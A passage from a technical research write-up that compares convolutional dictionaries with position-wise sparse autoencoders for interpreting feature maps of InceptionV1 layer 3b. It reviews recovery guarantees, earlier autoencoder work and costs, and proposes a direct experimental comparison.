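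The column for random filters shows that untrained filters did about as well as patch-trained ones. The fixed operations must therefore account for much of the accuracy on Caltech-101, which makes it a crude measure of a dictionary's quality. The classifier also used the output of an encoder trained to imitate the solver's sparse codes instead of the codes themselves, because the encoder was faster.

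Kavukcuoglu also reports that in a pedestrian detection test, the system missed 11.5% of pedestrians at one false alarm per image, compared with 14.8% without the unsupervised training. The system without that training started from random filters, so we can't tell from this test whether convolutional training beats patch training.

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested this more directly in *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016, written in 2011). On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, they changed only how they pre-trained the first stage. Accuracy rose from 74.4% with patches to 77.6% with convolutional training. They saw no such gain on Caltech-101. They attribute the difference to the CIFAR-10 network's smaller feature maps, where redundancy between filters wastes a larger share of what the network can represent.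 This is plausible but untested. Their pre-training also used class labels, which ordinary sparse coding doesn't.

Bristow and Lucey describe an application outside recognition, reconstructing the three-dimensional paths of moving points from two-dimensional video. Shifts are the main difficulty because the same movement can start at any moment in a recording. A dictionary learned by convolutional sparse coding gave a lower error than one learned from patches.

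### Can the solver find the right code?

Neighbouring columns of $D$ can be very similar, so different placements of the filters might add up to nearly the same signal. This makes it unclear whether a solver can recover the few non-zero coefficients that produced a signal, even when the dictionary is known. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, show why the standard recovery guarantee is almost useless for convolutional dictionaries and replace it with a better one.

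The standard answer depends on the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns of length one. It covers two common solvers. Orthogonal Matching Pursuit adds one column at a time, always the one that best matches what is still unexplained. Basis Pursuit looks for the exact reconstruction with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Both recover the true code if its total number of non-zeros is less than

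$$\frac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big).$$

For the two-sample motif, $\mu$ is 0.48 and the limit is 1.54 non-zeros, so the guarantee covers only one occurrence of the motif, even in a signal with a million samples. Better filters don't help much. With many filters of length $n$, the coherence is at least about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, so the limit is at most about $\tfrac12(1 + \sqrt{2n})$. For filters of length 64, that is six non-zeros, however long the signal is.

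The limit is so low because it counts non-zeros that can't interfere with each other. Two filters placed far apart share no samples, so their inner product is zero and no solver could confuse them. Papyan and colleagues therefore count non-zeros locally. For each patch of length $n$, they collect the coefficients of all filters that overlap it, which come from $2n - 1$ neighbouring locations. They call this group a stripe, write $\gamma_i$ for the stripe at location $i$, and use the number of non-zeros in the fullest one:

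$$\lVert \Gamma \rVert_{0,\infty} = \max_i \lVert \gamma_i \rVert_0 .$$

They prove that both solvers recover the true code if

$$\lVert \Gamma \rVert_{0,\infty} < \frac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big).$$

The number on the right is the same as before, but it now limits the non-zeros in each stripe instead of in the whole signal. For the motif, a stripe covers three locations and may contain one non-zero. A signal of 300 samples can therefore contain 100 occurrences, three samples apart, and the guarantee still holds. The proof works because one non-zero disturbs another only if their filters overlap, and by at most $\mu$, so limiting the count within a stripe limits the total disturbance.

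Papyan and colleagues tested the result with two filters of length 64, designed for a low coherence of 0.09, and signals of 640 samples. The theorem allows six non-zeros in each stripe of 127 locations, or about 30 in the whole signal if they are evenly spread. The standard condition allows only six in the whole signal. They generated 500 random codes for each number of non-zeros they tried, from 1 to 300. Both solvers kept succeeding well beyond the theorem's limit, which is normal for a worst-case guarantee.

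For photographs, even the local condition is very strict. Filters for edges and blobs are smooth, so they closely resemble copies of themselves shifted by one pixel. Once that similarity reaches one third, the guarantee covers only one non-zero per stripe. With 9 × 9 filters, that is one active coefficient, across all the filters, in a block of 17 × 17 locations. Papyan and colleagues also derive a sharper condition, which gives less weight to non-zeros at distances where the filters have little similarity. But both conditions apply only when the dictionary is already known, so they don't guarantee that alternating between codes and filters will find the right filters.

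### From a solver to an encoder

A solver needs many steps to compute the code for each new image, whereas an encoder needs only one pass. Kavukcuoglu trained an encoder alongside the solver by adding a penalty for the difference between the encoder's output and the solver's code. The encoder applied one layer of filters and then shrank small values towards zero.

An encoder this simple can't fully reproduce the solver's output, because it doesn't subtract what neighbouring coefficients already explain, and no single threshold makes up for this at every motif strength. Suppose the encoder uses the motif as its filter and removes every response below 0.5. A motif of strength 1 gives responses of 0.48, 1 and 0.48, and only the correct one remains. But a motif of strength 2 gives 0.96, 2 and 0.96, so all three remain, and a motif of strength 0.4 is removed.

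Makhzani and Frey dropped the solver completely. The encoder of their convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder has several convolutional layers, typically with 5 × 5 filters, and the linear decoder has larger filters, typically 11 × 11. The decoder computes the same sum $\sum_i d_i * z_i$ as before, so its filters are the dictionary.

Without a strong constraint, such an autoencoder learns nothing useful. Each filter can become a single bright pixel, which copies the image into a coefficient map and back out. Makhzani and Frey found that this happened even when they randomly switched off half of the hidden units during training. The network copied the image into each of its 16 maps and used whichever copies remained.

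During training, the method keeps only the largest activation in each feature map and sets the rest to zero. It therefore keeps one position for each latent, whereas a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents at each position. With only one activation per map, a single-pixel filter can reproduce only one pixel of the image, so the filters have to represent larger patterns to lower the error.

Keeping only the largest activation in each feature map makes every filter contribute to every image, which favours common patterns. To learn rarer ones, Makhzani and Frey add a second rule that keeps each map's activation only in the images in the batch where it is strongest. With 128 maps, batches of 100 images and a limit of 5%, each map stays active in five images, and an image has on average 6.4 non-zero coefficients instead of 128. Every filter still receives a training signal from every batch,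 so none becomes permanently inactive. But if the limit is too low, the filters become so specialised that they no longer divide images into reusable parts.

Keeping only one winner per map is a crude substitute for the sparsity penalty. If a signal contains the same motif twice, the map for that motif can represent only one occurrence during training, and the other adds to the reconstruction error unless another map represents it. This should matter less for handwritten digits than for repetitive textures such as grass or brick. For ImageNet, Makhzani and Frey trained on 48 × 48 pixel crops, which leave less room for repetition, and obtained detectors for corners, circles and blobs.

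After training, they remove both rules and use all the encoder's positive outputs, because this gives better classification. The resulting maps are much denser than the codes used to train the decoder, so a strong response at one location no longer means that the filter responded more strongly there than at the other locations.

With these features and a simple classifier, the error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was 0.64% for one autoencoder with 128 maps and 0.48% for two stacked autoencoders. With labels for only 300 digits, the error was 3.47%, compared with 7.18% for a convolutional network trained on those labels alone. On photographs of house numbers, a single autoencoder with 256 maps reached 88.5% accuracy, below the 90.6% of a method based on k-means clustering. Adding a second autoencoder raised the accuracy to 93.1%.

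The comparison most relevant to shifted copies of a filter is on CIFAR-10, where Makhzani and Frey report considerable improvements over patch-based k-means with fewer than 256 maps. They attribute these improvements to the shift-invariant dictionary. We would expect the largest benefit with few maps, because a small dictionary has the least room for duplicates.

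## Would a convolutional dictionary suit feature maps better?

Convolutional sparse coding works on a feature map as it does on an image, with 480 or 512 channels instead of three colour channels. Its main advantage on images is that it avoids learning shifted copies of the same pattern, but a position-wise SAE already has less of that problem.

### Atoms that cover several cells

*Distributed Convolutional Dictionary Learning (DiCoDiLe)* (2019) gives the form for signals with many channels. Each atom spans all the channels, but each coefficient is still a single number. On a feature map, an atom is then a block of size $k \times k \times C$. Let $D_{m,\delta}$ be the part of atom $m$ that lies $\delta$ cells from its centre. The reconstruction at position $p$ is

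$$\hat{x}_p = \sum_m \sum_{\delta} D_{m,\delta}\, z_{m,\,p-\delta},$$

where $\delta$ runs over the $k^2$ cells of the block. An active latent adds its pattern to several cells at once, and the vector in each cell is the sum of what nearby latents add to it.

With $k = 1$, the only offset is zero, and the formula becomes $\hat{x}_p = \sum_m D_m z_{m,p}$. This is the decoder of a position-wise SAE, apart from a constant, so the practical question is whether larger atoms would be better.

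On images, the shifted copies come from overlapping patches. Channel vectors don't overlap, because each activation belongs to exactly one vector. Their receptive fields do overlap, but the SAE reconstructs activations, not pixels. Makhzani and Frey's objection that 1 × 1 patches miss larger structures is also weaker here, because a single vector at layer 3b of InceptionV1 can reflect a region 91 pixels wide.

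The overlap would return if a researcher cut the map into overlapping 3 × 3 blocks and trained an ordinary SAE on them. At layer 3b, each block would be a vector of 9 × 480 = 4,320 numbers. A 3 × 3 pattern could fall wholly or partly inside a block at 25 different offsets, and the SAE might learn a separate latent for each. This is a good reason to use convolution for atoms wider than one cell.

### One edge, several latents

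Although channel vectors don't overlap, one event in the image still affects several of them. Suppose that a vertical edge changes the vectors in three neighbouring cells of a row. These vectors may all point in the same direction $a$, with the strongest in the middle. Or the network may represent "edge to my right", "edge in the middle" and "edge to my left" along three different directions $r$, $c$ and $l$. The table shows five cells of the row before and after the edge moves by one stride:

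| Edge centred on | One direction | Three directions |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 0, 0.5$a$, $a$, 0.5$a$, 0 | 0, $r$, $c$, $l$, 0 |
| Cell 4 | 0, 0, 0.5$a$, $a$, 0.5$a$ | 0, 0, $r$, $c$, $l$ |

With one direction, a position-wise SAE needs only one latent, whose activations move along the grid with the edge. A wider atom could replace three activations with one, but it wouldn't reduce the number of latents. With three directions, the SAE needs three latents, which fire one after another in any given cell as the edge passes. At each step, the three fire in adjacent cells, so a single atom three cells wide, $(r, c, l)$, can replace them all.

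The stride at 3b is 8 pixels, so an edge that moves by 4 pixels ends up halfway between two cells. If the network represents the shifted edge along other directions, the convolutional dictionary needs another atom, because its codes can move an atom only by whole cells. The dictionary can merge latents that fire together in neighbouring cells, but not latents that replace one another as a pattern moves within a stride. Aliasing creates duplicates of the second kind, which larger atoms would not remove.

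It is unknown how often either case occurs in InceptionV1, but a researcher could do a first check with an existing SAE. They could put its codes back into their grids, count how often latent $j$ is active one cell to the right of latent $i$, and compare this with the count after shuffling positions within each image. With 3,840 latents, there are about 14.7 million ordered pairs for each offset, which is manageable. Groups of latents that nearly always fire in the same arrangement are candidates for merging. If such groups are rare, a wider decoder would help little.

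### A wider decoder

Researchers have applied atoms wider than one position to feature maps, though mostly to maps from networks that they had trained in the same way. For handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey trained a second autoencoder, with filters three cells wide, on the pooled maps of the first. *A Generative Model for Deep Convolutional Learning* (2015) also stacks convolutional dictionaries, each of which decomposes the pooled output of the one below. *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (2022) builds sparse coding into the classifier's own layers, so that applying a layer's dictionary to the layer's output reconstructs the input to that layer. These methods don't explain a network like InceptionV1, whose ordinary convolutions come without such a dictionary.

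A closer precedent is *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), which trained three or four autoencoders at different depths of a convolutional network. Each encoder and decoder had three convolutional layers. The loss also compared the network's output probabilities with and without the autoencoder inserted, so the reconstruction could differ slightly from the original activations as long as the network's output stayed the same. But a decoder with several layers generally doesn't give each latent a fixed pattern, so there is no dictionary to inspect.

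The group crosscoders that Gorton trained on layer 3b come nearer to a convolutional dictionary. Their atoms have one block for each rotation or reflection, whereas a wide convolutional atom would have one for each neighbouring cell. A crosscoder also predicts its blocks separately for each sample, while in a convolutional dictionary the atoms placed at neighbouring positions must add up to one feature map.

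A decoder whose atoms span several positions can always reproduce a position-wise decoder by setting every cell except the centre to zero. On images, such single-cell filters only copy pixels, but on feature maps they would be the atoms of an ordinary SAE. The best 3 × 3 dictionary can therefore never have higher reconstruction error than the best 1 × 1 dictionary with the same number of latents and the same limit on activations, so reconstruction error alone is a poor test of which suits feature maps better.

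### A wider encoder

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, widened only the encoder. It applies $K \times K$ filters to the feature map, keeps the largest activations at each position, and passes them to the usual decoder, shared across positions. They call the model a transcoder, which usually means a model that predicts a layer's output from its input, but they describe theirs as an SAE variant.

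They trained it on feature maps from a DINOv3 convolutional network, computed from a million ImageNet pictures. Each map had 768 channels on a 16 × 16 grid. (They call the network ResNeXt Large but probably mean ConvNeXt Large, which has 768 channels at that depth.) The model kept 64 latents active per position, and they trained it until it explained 85% of the variance.

The appendices on the model's design, training and further experiments give neither the kernel size nor a comparison with a plain SAE. The 85% figure doesn't provide that comparison either, because it was a target for stopping. Zhou and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, using pictures generated to activate each one. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly four such pictures shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The latents averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. This suggests the latents are easier to interpret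 than single neurons, but we would expect the same of a plain SAE.

With a 1 × 1 decoder and a separate sparsity limit or penalty at each position, the best code for a vector depends only on that vector and the dictionary. Widening the encoder to include neighbouring positions therefore can't lower the best possible loss, and can only help a simple encoder get closer to that code, for example when the neighbours indicate which of two similar latents is responsible.

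However, changing the encoder alone can change what the latents represent. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained three encoders on activations from the language model GPT-2: the usual single layer, a network with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and a solver that took 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o then tested how well descriptions of 500 latents from each encoder predicted where those latents fire. The median F1 was about 0.6 for the single layer and the solver, but 0.83 for the network with a hidden layer. That network's latents were much more interpretable even though it saw no other positions, so a spatially wide encoder that beats a plain SAE might do so because it is more powerful, rather than because it sees other positions.

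In the most relevant test of using neighbours, Mencattini and colleagues gave their spatial SAE a convolutional encoder on DINOv2, and it did not improve F1. A wider encoder also makes latents harder to locate. At layer 3b, 3 × 3 filters extend the region that can activate a latent from 91 to 107 pixels, while the latent's atom still contributes to only one cell.

### A spatial penalty

A position-wise SAE with a spatial penalty keeps the encoder and decoder at 1 × 1 and changes only the loss. This suits a lawn better than a 3 × 3 "grass" atom would, because that atom would need smaller atoms to follow an irregular outline.

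A convolutional dictionary suits the edge with three directions better than a smoothness penalty does. The penalty raises the loss for switching from $r$ to $c$ to $l$, even though the network does represent the edge that way. The local part of Mencattini and colleagues' code could represent the change, but it would still use three latents, whereas a single wide atom represents the whole sequence. The two designs solve different problems, so a layer with both lawns and edges might need both.

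The table compares the options for layer 3b, with eight latents per channel, or 3,840 in total. Weight counts are in millions and exclude the small bias terms.

| Design | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | Can merge latents that fire side by side | One direction per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-wise SAE | 1.84 | 1.84 | No | Yes |
| The same with a spatial penalty | 1.84 | 1.84 | No | Yes |
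| 3 × 3 encoder, 1 × 1 decoder | 16.6 | 1.84 | No | Yes |
| 1 × 1 encoder, 3 × 3 decoder | 1.84 | 16.6 | Yes | No |
| 3 × 3 encoder and decoder | 16.6 | 16.6 | Yes | No |

### What wider atoms cost

The most obvious drawback is that the decoder has nine times as many weights, so each latent needs enough examples to fit 4,320 weights instead of 480. Training also requires keeping the vectors in their original spatial arrangement. A 3 × 3 decoder reconstructs each cell from the codes of nine cells, and if the encoder is also 3 × 3, those codes depend on a 5 × 5 block of 25 channel vectors. A batch of 4,096 vectors would then contain only about 160 such blocks.

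Larger atoms also complicate experiments on the network. To steer it with an ordinary latent, a researcher adds a multiple of one direction to the vector at one position. A 3 × 3 atom has nine parts, so the researcher must change nine vectors together, and at the edge of the grid, part of the atom falls outside. The nine parts may also point in different directions, in which case no single direction represents the feature.

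Convolutional dictionaries also make the connections between layers harder to interpret, for the same reason. Suppose a 3 × 3 convolution links two layers, each with its own dictionary. If both dictionaries are position-wise and we ignore nonlinearities, nine numbers describe how strongly a latent in the first layer affects a latent in the second, one for each offset. With 3 × 3 atoms in the first layer and a 3 × 3 encoder in the second, the offsets cover a 7 × 7 area, so each pair of latents needs 49 numbers.

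Neighbouring codes also compete with each other. In a position-wise SAE, a cell's vector can draw on 3,840 latents. With a 3 × 3 decoder, it can draw on the same latents at nine positions, or 34,560 combinations of latent and position. Papyan and colleagues show that the severity of this competition depends on how much an atom resembles shifted copies of itself. In the edge example, the atom (0.5$a$, $a$, 0.5$a$) has a similarity of 0.67 with its copy one cell along. For $(r, c, l)$, the similarity is zero if the three directions are at right angles. Competition is therefore worst when neighbouring cells share a direction, which is also when a wide atom has no latents to merge. A one-pass encoder would then tend to activate several copies of the atom where one is enough.

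A subtler problem is that the sparsity penalty can favour atoms that merge separate features. If $r$, $c$ and $l$ have length one, a position-wise SAE describes the edge with three activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of $3\lambda$. A wide atom must also have length one overall, so it is $(r, c, l)/\sqrt{3}$, with an activation of $\sqrt{3}$ and a penalty of about $1.73\lambda$. The lower penalty encourages useful merging, but it applies to any combination that recurs in neighbouring cells. If dogs in the training photographs usually stand on grass, an atom with a paw in one cell and grass in the cell below might also reduce the loss. This would be hedging across space, and a dictionary with larger atoms has more opportunities for it.

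### The comparison that is missing

A non-exhaustive search found no direct comparison of convolutional and position-wise dictionaries on the activations of a convolutional network. The closest work is *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025), which defines a convolutional SAE, a standard SAE, and a third type that learns its filters as combinations of waves. The third type first selects which latents an image may use, then where each is active.

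Tolooshams and colleagues trained on images and synthetic signals and left the activations of large models to future work. On natural images, their wave-based SAE reconstructed 32 × 32 pictures better than the standard SAE and with fewer latents, whereas on 8 × 8 patches the two could reconstruct about equally well. The wave-based SAE's decoder also sums convolutions, so the 32 × 32 result is some evidence for sharing patterns across locations. But the standard SAE in that comparison encodes a whole picture as one vector, so it has to learn separate atoms for different locations. A position-wise SAE already shares its atoms across locations, so it would not have this problem. Tolooshams and colleagues also found that the convolutional SAE failed at resolutions it had not seen in training, which matters little for a feature map of fixed size.

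Layer 3b of InceptionV1 would suit a direct test. Researchers have already catalogued many of its features, and its receptive field is small enough to leave a large central area unaffected by padding. In the work on missing curve detectors, Gorton saved compute at this layer by training SAEs only on the outputs of the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters. The 5 × 5 filters supply just 96 channels, so with eight latents per channel, even a 3 × 3 decoder would have fewer than 0.7 million weights. Training on those channels would be a low-compute pilot before training on all 480.

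All the models should train on the same photographs, but it is less obvious how to match them fairly:

- **Sparsity.** The models should have the same number of active latents per image. A limit of 32 per position allows 25,088 on the 28 × 28 grid. If a model with a 3 × 3 decoder had the same limit at every position, up to 288 active latents could contribute to each cell, compared with 32 in a position-wise SAE. It is fairer to give each model the same total and let it choose where to use it.
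- **Parameters.** With the decoder weights of a 3,840-latent position-wise SAE, a 3 × 3 dictionary could have only about 427 atoms, fewer than the layer has channels. It makes more sense to match in the other direction and give the position-wise SAE 34,560 latents. The comparison also needs a position-wise SAE with 3,840, because more latents may produce more duplicates.
- **Encoders.** A 3 × 3 encoder with a 1 × 1 decoder would show how much of any improvement comes from the encoder alone.

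Erdogan and Lucic ran a similar check for rotation by giving ordinary SAEs four times as many latents. On simple shapes, this hardly narrowed the gap to the equivariant SAEs, so size alone does not explain the benefit of the built-in symmetry.

The main outcome should be the number of latents that are duplicates under shifts. An appendix to Gorton's paper on group crosscoders describes a suitable method for rotations but reports no results. The method records each latent's activation on every transformed copy of every image, then checks whether rearranging one latent's record makes it match another's. For shifts, a researcher could extend the earlier sliding-crop test from one stride to three, or 24 pixels, and record each latent's activation at a fixed cell. Two latents are probably duplicates if shifting one record by $s$ pixels makes it match the other. When $s$ is a multiple of 8, a wide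 atom might merge the two latents. Otherwise the duplication comes from the position within a stride, and a 3 × 3 dictionary should have just as many such pairs as a position-wise one.

The learned atoms provide a second test. If most of an atom's squared length is in its central cell, the atom is nearly position-wise. If an atom extends over all nine cells but every cell points in the same direction, it reduces the number of activations without merging any latents. Only atoms whose cells point in clearly different directions represent something that a single position-wise latent can't. To measure this, a researcher can write the atom as a 9-by-480 matrix, with one row per cell, and compute how much of it a single direction, scaled separately for each cell, can reproduce.

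Even these atoms could combine features that only happen to occur together, such as the paw and the grass. A researcher could check this with photographs that contain only half of the pattern, such as a paw on a wooden floor. If the latent still fires and adds grass to the reconstruction of the cell below, or if it doesn't fire and another latent represents the paw, the dictionary has merged two things that the network represents separately.
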